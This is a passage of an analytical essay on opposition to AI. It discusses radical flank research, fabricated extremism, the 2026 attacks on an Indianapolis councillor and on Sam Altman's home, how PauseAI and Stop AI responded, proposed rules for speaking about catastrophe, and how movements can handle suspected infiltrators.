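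The kind of tactic also matters. The worst real-world losses of public support followed violence, which frightens people, whereas a blocked road delays them. But the tactic cannot be the whole explanation, because the stone-throwers in the second experiment by Simpson and colleagues still made the peaceful group look better. Readers in that experiment knew they were judging two groups, while many people in Barcelona may have seen the rioters and 15-M as part of the same crowd.

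The experimental results differ most on support for the cause itself. Extreme tactics usually reduced it in the six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, but Simpson and colleagues found no reduction. Simpson's participants also read about a peaceful group with similar aims, which may have reminded them that the cause had reasonable supporters.

### AI protest and the April 2026 attacks

In April 2026 two attacks put violence by opponents of AI in the news. On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that the firebombing of Sam Altman's home followed four days later.

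Polls from before and after the shooting show no collapse in support for the cause named in the gunman's note, opposition to local data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* put opposition to new local data centres at 61 percent of American adults, up 12 points since February and March, while broader views of AI had stayed stable. The increase does not show that the shooting helped, since electricity bills and local disputes were also affecting opinion, but it makes a large and lasting loss of support unlikely.

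Fears about AI also remained widespread. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found more concern about AI than excitement. A Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. By then Jacob Coxon's resignation had drawn new attention to the subject, so the firebombing's effect cannot be separated out in the September figures. These polls also don't measure public opinion of PauseAI or Stop AI, which the experiments suggest would suffer first.

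A Social Change Lab experiment on AI campaigning tested messages rather than tactics. In March 2026, the lab gave 3,467 British adults texts about different harms from AI and measured how willing they then were to act. Human extinction was the least effective theme, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

### What this implies for fabricated extremism

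None of these protest studies tested an act that opponents had faked. But people who believe a faked act is real should react much as they would to a real one, at least until someone exposes it, so its effect should depend on whom they blame.

A forgery in a group's own name should do the most damage. The false Earth First! press releases, for example, made activists who had renounced tree spiking look like the radical group in the experiments. An invented extremist with no organisation, such as "Jonathan Doomer", is less certain to harm the movement. If the public sees the account as a separate fringe, it could even make PauseAI look more reasonable.

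Opponents therefore have to persuade people that the fringe and the moderates are the same, which is what extremist labelling does. Simpson and colleagues expected that if opponents managed this, "accurately or not", the moderates' gain would shrink and might become a loss. They did not test this prediction. In their second experiment, however, some of the radicals' bad reputation seemed to spread to the peaceful group, though other reactions outweighed it.

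Provocation should reduce support for a movement as much as sincere extremism does. *The activist's dilemma* notes that even in a movement that plans to avoid extreme behaviour, a few dissidents may incite others to it, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020). The paper was not about paid infiltrators, but the public would see the same act either way. Few people excuse calls for violence. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), a survey of 1,115 American adults in late April, 84 percent said politicians are never justified in calling for violence against their enemies, and 5 percent said they sometimes are.

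Exposing a fake may not repair all the damage. For *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson gave people false, damaging information about a candidate and corrected it immediately. Many accepted the correction but still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the claim. An exposed forgery might harm a movement in the same way, although her experiments concerned candidates.

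These effects are also limited to people who hear about the fake, and most fake accounts reach almost nobody. But a forger who wants arrests does not need a large audience, because police can act without a change in public opinion.

### Distrust inside the group

Infiltration can damage a group even if the public never hears of it. *The Impacts of State Surveillance on Political Assembly and Association* (Starr et al., 2008) draws on interviews with American activists whose groups had been under surveillance. The activists described losing members and donors, keeping fewer written records and becoming wary of newcomers. They also said that security took time away from organising and that people stopped discussing even lawful plans openly. This caution can look like secrecy to outsiders, which makes an accusation of extremism easier to believe.

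For *"Everyone Was Questioning Everything"* (2021), Nathan Stephens-Griffin interviewed environmentalists in Britain whom undercover police had spied on. They described harm to their relationships and mental health as well as to their campaigns, and he calls the overall effect "derailing". Many people spied on by officers such as Mark Kennedy suffered most after the officers were exposed, when they learned that a close friend or partner had been a police officer using a false identity.

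Interviews are better evidence of how the harm happens than of how common it is. People who noticed nothing have little to report, and those who quit early are hard to find. Activists may also blame surveillance for a decline that had other causes, as Gary Marx warned.

Christian Davenport's *How Social Movements Die* (2015) follows one organisation much more closely. The Republic of New Africa, founded in Detroit in 1968, wanted an independent black country in five southern states. Davenport built a database from the records of the police and federal agencies that watched the group, so that he could compare what the authorities did with how the group changed over time.

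Davenport argues that outside repression and internal quarrels and exhaustion combine to end movements. Earlier researchers had usually blamed one or the other. In his account, leaders tell members what repression to expect and prepare them for it. Repression does the most damage when it differs from what they prepared for, because members then lose trust in their leaders and each other.

The Republic of New Africa expected open attack and had armed guards. In March 1969, a shoot-out outside a Detroit church left one police officer dead, and police stormed the building and arrested more than 140 people. The group survived that, but according to Davenport it was less prepared for informants, whose presence fed suspicion among members who already disagreed about strategy, and within a year the two brothers who led it had fallen out. A small group that wanted to secede from the United States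 would have struggled anyway, and we can't tell from one case how much longer it would have lasted without informants.

If Davenport is right, warning members about infiltration could reduce the shock of discovering it. But the activists whom Starr and colleagues interviewed were well aware of surveillance, and the precautions they took added to the harm.

### When exposure hurts the sponsor

*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) defines *backfire* as what happens when an unjust act, such as violent repression, strengthens solidarity among its targets, wins them outside support and reduces support for the perpetrators. The article also cites Ruud Koopmans's study of far-right mobilisation in Germany from 1990 to 1994. In that study, police intervention on the spot tended to escalate protest, especially when it was inconsistent, while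 bans and trials reduced participation.

The social scientist Brian Martin argues that an attack backfires only if people see it as unjust and news of it reaches those who care. The perpetrators can prevent this by hiding the attack, discrediting the target, offering another explanation, referring complaints to slow official bodies, or intimidating witnesses. A covert smear discredits the target while hiding the attack.

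*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) shows why that combination is useful to a government. In its mathematical model, the public assigns a probability, *q*, that activists would benefit rather than harm it if they won. When people see the government repress the activists, they infer that a protest would succeed, but they still have to decide whether the activists deserve their support. The government can use resources to hide the repression. A smear that lowers *q* therefore also protects the government if the repression comes to light, since fewer people will want to side with the activists.

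The civil rights movement is the best-known case of backfire. In polls that Wasow cites, about 5 percent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem in December 1962. By mid-1963, after police in Birmingham had turned dogs and fire hoses on peaceful marchers, 48 percent did. Wasow found that nonviolent protest influenced press coverage most when officials or vigilantes attacked the protesters. But those attacks happened in front of cameras, whereas COINTELPRO stayed secret for fifteen years.

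Exposure of these methods eventually damaged the FBI's reputation. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the bureau fell from 84 percent in 1965 to 37 percent in 1975. Watergate and a general loss of trust in government account for some of that fall. By then several of the targeted groups had already shrunk or split, so the change in public opinion came too late to help them.

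Companies can often blame an employee or a contractor, as Bonner & Associates and Leading the Future did. The loss of reputation that Pfau and colleagues found in their front-group experiment also threatens a company only if investigators can identify it.

Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, randomly assigned about 3,500 British adults to read different texts. Describing the enforcement of protest law as unjust improved attitudes to protest rights, but made people no more willing to act than an unrelated text did. Only a text about successful protests changed behaviour, raising by two percentage points the share who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP. A movement that exposes a plot against it may therefore win sympathy without gaining many active supporters.

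### Whether disavowal restores support

A disavowal is a movement's public statement that a person or act does not represent it. The radical flank experiments indirectly support making one, because moderates gained support when people saw them as separate from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues thought an explicit break would strengthen that effect, but their experiments did not test this, because the peaceful groups never commented on the radical ones.

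After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI condemned the violence and said the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, was not one of its activists. It disclosed that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI also condemned the attack, but Goldman reported that both groups still faced questions about it. Without a comparable group that stayed silent, there is no way to tell how much disavowing the attack helped.

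Research on blame for terrorism suggests that it can be hard to persuade people not to blame a whole group for violence by a few of its members. Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018) tested several ways of persuading Americans not to blame all Muslims for such attacks, and most failed. The one that worked pointed out that people do not blame all Christians or all white Americans for violence by individual members. This comparison might be less convincing coming from a campaign group, because people join a movement by choice and may share the attacker's stated fears.

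## Real violence and rules for rhetoric

Daniel Moreno-Gama, whom prosecutors accuse of attacking Sam Altman's home, seems to have shared the fears of AI safety campaigners. No evidence has emerged that an opponent planted, paid or encouraged him. The same is true of Sam Kirchner, a campaigner whose own group reported him as dangerous in November 2025. Even a movement that exposes forged posts still has to deal with people like these, which includes deciding how to talk about the danger it sees.

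### The attack on Altman's home

Alexis Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a sworn statement by an FBI agent, alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026 Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. It also alleges that he reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m., struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

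He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he must "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a sign from God to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

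Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes incendiary devices under federal law. California prosecutors brought eight more charges, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that two are for the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and that the state charges carry 19 years to life.

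His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a case so the defendant can get treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now, and that the defendant had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

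US Attorney Craig Missakian said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. That condition is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), but the Associated Press quoted him without it.

### Thirty-four messages and six roles

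PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives a fuller account of his 34 messages on its public Discord server. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had attended no events, joined no campaigns and held "no role in PauseAI". The group banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need the messages. Deleting them all would have made PauseAI look as if it was destroying evidence.

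*The Campaign to Kill American AI Runs Through San Francisco* (2026), published by Garry's List, a political site hostile to AI's critics, says instead that he "held six community roles within PauseAI". It calls him a PauseAI member and describes the firebombing as the violent peak of an anti-AI movement.

The two accounts may not conflict. On Discord, a *role* is a tag that a server's administrators create. Some roles give people powers, such as deleting others' messages. Others only change the colour of a name, open a channel or show which country someone lives in. Administrators can assign roles themselves or let newcomers pick their own by answering a few questions when they join, so someone could collect six roles in a minute without speaking to anybody.

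The number of roles matters much less than which roles he had and how he got them. A moderator's role would contradict PauseAI, but tags for his location and interests would not. The site's summary of its article gives the number without naming the roles. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that he "didn't get any further in onboarding or having any official role", which would fit the harmless explanation.

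PauseAI's admission that he was on its server is at level one of the five-level scale. PauseAI has an interest in denying that he did anything more, but investigators can check its denial against the server's records. The claim that he was active in the organisation is at level five.

### Stop AI reports its co-founder

Stop AI began in 2024 as a breakaway from PauseAI. Its founders, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI would not allow. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Reichstadter and two other Stop AI protesters were later arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

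In November 2025 Stop AI announced that Kirchner, a senior member, had allegedly made statements "renouncing nonviolence". According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the group said he had assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI feared that he would attack OpenAI's staff, so it warned the authorities and the AI companies and denounced him publicly. Callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, and the company told employees to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared, and Goldman reported in mid-April 2026 that he was still missing.

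These accusations come largely from people who had just fallen out with Kirchner, and no court has tested them. But Stop AI had little to gain by making them up, because its announcement linked its own name to a murder threat in the national press. The announcement also gave material to critics such as Garry's List, which counts the episode as part of a pattern of violence and says Kirchner "allegedly purchased weapons", although Stop AI says a colleague stopped him from doing so. But the warning gave OpenAI time to protect its staff. If Stop AI had kept quiet and Kirchner had shot someone, the movement would deservedly have suffered far more damage.

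PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. Transformer pointed out that PauseAI had organised a protest with the same man the year before. Both statements can be true, since he founded Stop AI in 2024, but PauseAI US would have been harder to catch out if it had mentioned the protest in its response.

### The record of anti-AI violence

In October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), which examines the violence so far and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. Few cases have been widely reported. Besides the two April attacks, The Soufan Center (2026), which studies terrorism, lists death threats against a local official in Michigan and a plot that authorities disrupted in June.

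| Date | Incident | Apparent grievance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kirchner allegedly threatens OpenAI's staff | The race to build superhuman AI |
| 6 April 2026 | Someone fires 13 bullets into the home of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson | A local data centre |
| 10 April 2026 | Attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Human extinction |
| May 2026 | The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigns, citing death threats | A local data centre |
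| June 2026 | Plot to kill senior officials at a martial arts event at the White House | Several, including data centres' use of water |

Only two of these cases are clearly connected to people who fear superhuman AI. The others involve complaints about land, water or power, which residents would have had even if nobody had predicted extinction. Five incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the list leaves out unreported threats.

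Researchers on extremism describe a similar mixture. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* traces opposition to AI to worries about jobs, the environment and surveillance, and finds these worries across the political spectrum. It cautions that the two April attacks "do not establish a unified movement". Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse*, published by the counterterrorism centre at West Point, suggests that opposition to AI may be producing grievances and targets that fit no familiar terrorist category. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that violence against technology is decades and perhaps centuries old. It warns against treating legitimate concerns as a security problem, as police analysts did when they listed complaints about electricity bills as a sign of danger.

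### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

After the attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made a more careful version of the argument to Goldman. She acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that when prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, some young, anxious followers looking for purpose will turn to extreme action without anyone asking them to.

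Moreno-Gama's document gives her some support, because he devoted a whole part of it to extinction. Illness may also have played a part, but psychosis could explain only why he acted, not why he chose Altman. Some campaigners have also said reckless things. In 2025 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, the podcaster Acutus later targeted, as director of public engagement. It soon parted with him after learning he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

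Campaigners can answer that the warnings may be true. An engineer who expects a dam to fail should say so, even if some listener might attack the dam's owner. This is a good reason to keep warning people, but it doesn't refute Weiss-Blatt, since a true warning can push someone towards violence as easily as a false one. Still, she can't settle the matter by pointing to the possible harm of speaking, because that has to be weighed against the harm of leaving people uninformed, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

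Industry leaders have made similar statements. In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hours after the attack he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to tone down their rhetoric. So it is unfair to blame only campaigners for spreading the idea. But a frightening claim may be just as dangerous, and perhaps more convincing, when an executive makes it. Campaigners also tend to name particular companies and people as the cause, which executives don't.

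PauseAI's main reply is that organised groups hold people back from violence. Without them, it argues, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, draws a parallel with the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

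The two AI cases fit this theory only partly. Kirchner's colleagues noticed a change in him, intervened and raised the alarm, which nobody would have done for an isolated man. Moreno-Gama, however, had already found two nonviolent groups. Newsday (2026) reports that, according to his lawyer, he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. If the prosecution is right, he knew about the peaceful options and gave up on them. He was only loosely involved in both groups, so his case is weak evidence of how closer involvement would have affected him.

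In experiments for *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political messages that differed by only a few words. Some contained mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, while others used neutral wording. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. Kalmoe measured attitudes, and people who support violence in a survey may never commit it.

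His result supports part of Weiss-Blatt's argument, because it shows that speech can affect a susceptible minority even when the speaker doesn't call for violence. But he tested combat metaphors, not predictions of disaster. Such metaphors appear in many ordinary campaign speeches and in any executive's talk of a "war" for AI talent, though not in a calm statement that AI might cause extinction.

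Rare effects are also almost impossible to measure. If a warning reached 100 million people and moved one in 50 million of them to violence, it would produce two attackers, and no survey or experiment could detect the effect. Warnings about extinction could therefore contribute to an occasional attack even though nearly everyone who hears them remains peaceful. One attacker's reading list can't prove that they do, because without the warnings he might have turned to violence for another cause.

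### Yudkowsky's airstrike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, published an essay in *Time* in March 2023 calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI models. He proposed that governments agree to limit computing power and track the chips. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of them, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that this risked war.

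Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce an international agreement, by bombing data centres if needed. Many readers summarised this as a call to bomb data centres, leaving out who would do it. He later explained that he did not mean violence by individuals, which he thought would not work. Governments threaten force in other agreements too, and a person can think air forces should be ready to destroy an illegal nuclear weapons plant without wanting private citizens to attack power stations.

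Critics often treat state force and private violence as steps on one path. According to Transformer, the philosopher Émile Torres warned in 2025 that people in the movement might start talking about "the use of force, military strikes, or targeted killings", and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. That list groups a military strike under a treaty, which requires decisions by governments, with the killing of a researcher, which one person with a gun could carry out.

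The misreading is sometimes honest. Yudkowsky argued that the danger was worse than the risk of nuclear war, and a reader who believes him but doubts that governments will ever act may wonder who else should. People quoting a speaker briefly can also easily leave out the conditions, as happened with Missakian's remark about terrorism. Yudkowsky defended plain language about force, arguing that all laws ultimately rest on it and that hiding this behind euphemisms is dishonest. He has a point, and campaigners can speak plainly about force while stating its limits in the same sentence: governments, acting under a treaty and after a warning, might have to destroy an illegal data centre, but no private person has any right to.

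### Rules for speaking about a catastrophe

A person who believes that AI could kill everyone would need several further beliefs to conclude that he should kill an executive: that disaster is nearly certain unless someone acts, that particular individuals are to blame, that hurting them would prevent the disaster, and that nothing lawful would. A movement can warn people honestly without encouraging these beliefs, some of which are plainly false. Killing the head of one AI company would leave its staff, its computers and all its competitors in place, and would probably reduce public support for the movement.

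Four rules follow from this.

Speakers should give a probability and their reasons for it. "We are all going to die" implies that the speaker can't be wrong and that nothing can help. "I think there is about a one in five chance, because nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than its makers" is still alarming, but listeners can question the number and ask what would lower it. The number should be honest even when it is high, so someone who believes the chance is 95 percent should say so and explain what could change it.

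They should also name a lawful action as specifically as possible. A speech that ends with "it's time to act" leaves frightened people to decide for themselves what acting means. It is better to tell them that a committee votes on a bill next Tuesday and give them the committee's telephone number. A group that uses civil disobedience should say exactly which laws it is prepared to break and that it will harm nobody.

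Speakers should criticise people's decisions without treating them as less than human. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura and colleagues, students gave what they believed were stronger electric shocks to people they had heard described as "animalistic". Calling someone a murderer is dangerous for a different reason, because most people think it is right to use force to stop a murderer who is about to kill. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference and called Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs a trust that helps govern Anthropic, a murderer. Campaigners can say that a company's decisions endanger lives, and name the people who made them, without using that word, and they have no reason to publish anyone's home address.

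The hardest rule is to answer ambiguous calls to act. On 3 December 2025 Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Thousands of campaigners have probably written something similar before a petition or a march. PauseAI gave him a warning over a message but did not say whether it was this one. On Stop AI's public forum he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting there after getting a "firm 'yes'". The attack came several months later.

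Stop AI's answer was correct, but it ended the conversation. A moderator could have given the same answer and also asked him privately what he meant, whether he was thinking of hurting anyone, and whether he was all right. *Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill and colleagues, examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that in about 64 percent of cases the attacker had told family or friends of his intention. Most people who make vague or angry remarks never attack anyone, though, so a moderator should start with a question and keep a copy of the exchange. If the person mentions a target, a weapon or a date, the moderator should go to the police and warn whoever is at risk, as Stop AI did with Kirchner.

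Moderators can follow this rule without working out who they are dealing with. The same reply suits a keen newcomer who chose his words badly, someone who is ill, and a provocateur hoping others will join in.

### The Birmingham commitment card

The best-known code of this kind comes from the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Volunteers had to sign a card with ten "commandments" before they could march. They promised to meditate daily on the life of Jesus, to remember that the movement sought "justice and reconciliation — not victory", and to be courteous to friend and foe. They also promised to refrain from "the violence of fist, tongue, or heart" and to follow a captain's directions at each demonstration. Organisers also trained them, partly by acting out the abuse they could expect.

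The bottom of the card listed other ways to help, such as driving, cooking for volunteers, typing and handing out leaflets, so people who could not promise to stay calm when someone hit them could still take part.

PauseAI and Stop AI have made some similar commitments, in their own statements and in what their leaders told Goldman.

| | Birmingham card | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Volunteers who signed | Volunteers, whom leaders vet; users of the public server face lighter checks | Members and forum users |
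| Peaceful lawbreaking | Yes: marchers defied a court order | No | Yes, such as blocking OpenAI's doors |
| Speech | No violence "of tongue"; courtesy to opponents | Leaders keep tight control of the group's messages | Nonviolence in "actions and statements" |
| Enforcement | A captain at each demonstration | Warnings, bans and expulsion | Bans for talk of violence; both founders removed in 2025 |

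The Birmingham organisers met their volunteers in churches and could watch how they behaved, which gave them a big advantage over PauseAI's moderators, who may know a person only by a username. But the card applied only to those who had signed it. In early May, when onlookers grew violent, the organiser James Bevel borrowed a police bullhorn and told the crowd to leave.

The card also left volunteers free to say how bad segregation was, even as it governed how they treated their opponents. That is a useful model for people who believe that AI threatens everyone's life.

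### What the rules cost

The most serious drawback is that warnings may become weaker than the speaker's real beliefs. After an attack, a group's press officer will be tempted to replace "this could kill everyone" with "there are important concerns". If the group privately puts the chance of extinction at one in five, the softer statement misleads the public. Campaigners may lose little by putting other dangers first, since extinction was the least effective theme in Social Change Lab's experiment, but officials who have to plan for the worst still need to hear the group's real estimate.

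Strict rules can also drive away the people who most need restraint. PauseAI protected its reputation by expelling Kirchner and Reichstadter, but they then formed a more radical group where PauseAI had no influence over them. Expelling them may still have been right, since keeping them could have led the whole organisation to adopt their methods.

Moderation takes time that volunteers would rather spend on campaigning, and it will produce false alarms. A careless report to the police could harm an innocent person, especially one who is already unwell, and members who see it happen may stop talking openly. Once a movement publishes a code, opponents can also search old posts for violations of it.

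And a pledge does nothing to keep out people who are willing to lie. An infiltrator can sign it as easily as anyone else.

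## Dealing with a suspected infiltrator

Once members realise that an infiltrator can sign their code of conduct without meaning it, they usually try to work out who the infiltrator is. Urging people to break the law is the most obvious sign of a provocateur, but sincere members sometimes do it too. Because sincere members normally far outnumber infiltrators, most people suspected for this reason are innocent.

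### Why behaviour rarely reveals an infiltrator

In a hypothetical movement of 1,000 members, 10 are infiltrators. Three of the infiltrators (30 percent) urge others to break the law, and so do about 20 of the sincere members (2 percent). Only about 13 percent of the people who urge lawbreaking are therefore infiltrators, even though an infiltrator is 15 times as likely as a sincere member to do it. Looking for people who urge lawbreaking would also miss the other seven infiltrators.

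The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In words, take the share of members who are infiltrators and urge lawbreaking, and divide it by the share of all members who urge it. In symbols, *I* stands for an infiltrator, *S* for a sincere member and *U* for urging lawbreaking, and P(*I* | *U*) means the probability of *I* given *U*:

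P(*I* | *U*) = P(*U* | *I*) × P(*I*) ÷ [P(*U* | *I*) × P(*I*) + P(*U* | *S*) × P(*S*)]

With the numbers above, this is (0.30 × 0.01) ÷ (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99), or about 0.13.

These inputs are only illustrative. Nobody knows the true figures for any movement, and the answer changes a great deal with them.

| Assumption changed | Infiltrators who urge lawbreaking | Sincere members who do | Chance that someone who urges it is an infiltrator |
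|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 19.8 | 13% |
| 1 infiltrator instead of 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 1.5% |
| 50 infiltrators | 15 | 19 | 44% |
| Every infiltrator urges lawbreaking | 10 | 19.8 | 34% |
| 10% of sincere members do | 3 | 99 | 3% |
| 0.2% of sincere members do | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The last two rows support Chase's (2017) view that sincere militants create a "fertile environment" for paid agents. Where many members talk about smashing windows, a provocateur sounds like everyone else. In a disciplined group, the same talk is much better evidence that the speaker is an agent, though even at a 60 percent probability, two in five accusations would be false.

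When infiltrators are rare, even a test that catches most of them can wrongly flag many more loyal people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. A lie detector set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. A more lenient setting would flag only about 40 loyal employees, but it would miss eight of the spies.

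People who investigate infiltrators for a living do look at behaviour. *The Fifteen Questions we work with* (Salmon and Lubbers, 2015) lists signs drawn from exposed British undercover officers. Many of these officers had a vehicle and ready cash, went out of their way to be helpful, never introduced their families, and disappeared after four or five years. But a list based on known officers cannot show how common these signs are among sincere activists, and Bayes' rule requires their frequency in both groups. Salmon and Lubbers warn that sincere people often show these signs too, since activists burn out and leave, and some have good reasons to avoid their families. They also say that informants and corporate spies follow different patterns.

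Several signs together are stronger evidence than one. If a second sign were also 15 times as common among infiltrators, and were unrelated to the first, the probability would rise from 13 to 69 percent. But one innocent fact can explain several signs. A sincere member who drives a van for a living would have a vehicle, good driving skills, regular absences and an employer who pays for petrol.

### Acting on conduct

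A group can respond to a suspected infiltrator's behavior without deciding whether the person is an infiltrator. Sterling (2020), who runs a nonprofit that supports humanitarian technology projects, recommends a code of conduct that bans the things provocateurs typically do. The group can then cite the code when it removes someone for breaking it, without accusing them of being an infiltrator. In 1919, the Lawrence strike committee similarly voted down the proposal to seize the machine guns before anyone knew that a spy had made it.

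The rule has to be precise, but members do not have to share a philosophy. *Undeterred* (Thomas-Hébert, 2026) describes how ACT UP, a New York group that campaigned over AIDS, wrote its guidelines. Some members thought violence was sometimes justified, so the guidelines left out the word "nonviolence" and instead ruled out bringing weapons or intentionally hurting anyone. The group had separate rules about what members could do to property.

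A group can deal with a breach in five steps:

1. Tell everyone the rule when they join, including who enforces it and how to appeal.
2. Warn a person who breaks it, in front of the people who heard the remark.
3. Remove the person if they do it again, or immediately if they bring a weapon or name a target. Two or three people who have no quarrel with them should decide, and should hear their side unless the danger is urgent.
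4. Record the date, the words, the witnesses and the decision, and leave out guesses about who the person works for. An opponent may one day read the file.
5. Tell the police and the possible victim if anyone is in danger, as Stop AI did when it expelled its co-founder.

The warning is partly meant for anyone listening in. When a woman at an early meeting of Collective Action Now, Thomas-Hébert's name for a protest group founded in New York in 2016, suggested damaging property, other members answered that the group was nonviolent. One of them said all they could do was keep repeating this, in case someone was taping the meeting or an undercover officer was there. A clear refusal in front of witnesses could also help members if a prosecutor later claims they were willing to commit the crime.

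Members may hesitate to call the police about someone they think works for the police. They should still call, because they are probably wrong about who he works for, and because a plot that an agent encourages can involve a real bomb, as Fran Trutt's did.

Sincere members can do as much damage as infiltrators, so the same rule should apply to both. During an action at the Statue of Liberty, one member of Collective Action Now climbed the statue without telling the others and held off the police for several hours. A colleague said afterwards that the group would have been finished if an officer had died or been badly hurt.

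Rules of conduct won't expose an infiltrator who follows them. Before the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto, an Ontario police officer named Bindo Showan spent a year among activists in nearby cities. He always had time to help, had a truck and often paid for food and drink. Some people suspected him early on, but he often presented their suspicion as racism, according to Upping the Anti's *Political Policing and the Surveillance Matrix*. That reply worked because it could easily have been true, and a group that relies on hunches will treat some people unfairly because of their race.

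The best protection against a quiet informant is to limit what any one person can access. Sterling borrows the business security principle of "least privilege", which means giving people only the keys, passwords and money their task requires. She also suggests moving people under suspicion to low-risk jobs such as handing out leaflets. Starting every newcomer on such jobs would be fairer, since otherwise a rumour is enough to demote someone.

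### The argument over mixed tactics

Chase bases his advice on how provocateurs behave. He knows of no documented case in which a paid agent encouraged activists to use civil resistance and stay nonviolent, and infers that violence must serve the opponents' interests. Mary Jo Cook, the FBI informant who tried to be "a voice of reason" among antiwar veterans, is close to an exception. The inference is still reasonable for provocateurs, whose job is to cause harm, but it doesn't apply to informants, who may want a group to stay calm so they can keep watching it.

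Chase (2021) argues that movements succeed through unity, wide participation, planning and nonviolent discipline, and that provocateurs try to undermine all four. He therefore advises sincere activists to study what provocateurs do and avoid doing the same. According to Waging Nonviolence, his handbook recommends training and affinity groups, which are small teams of people who know each other and act together.

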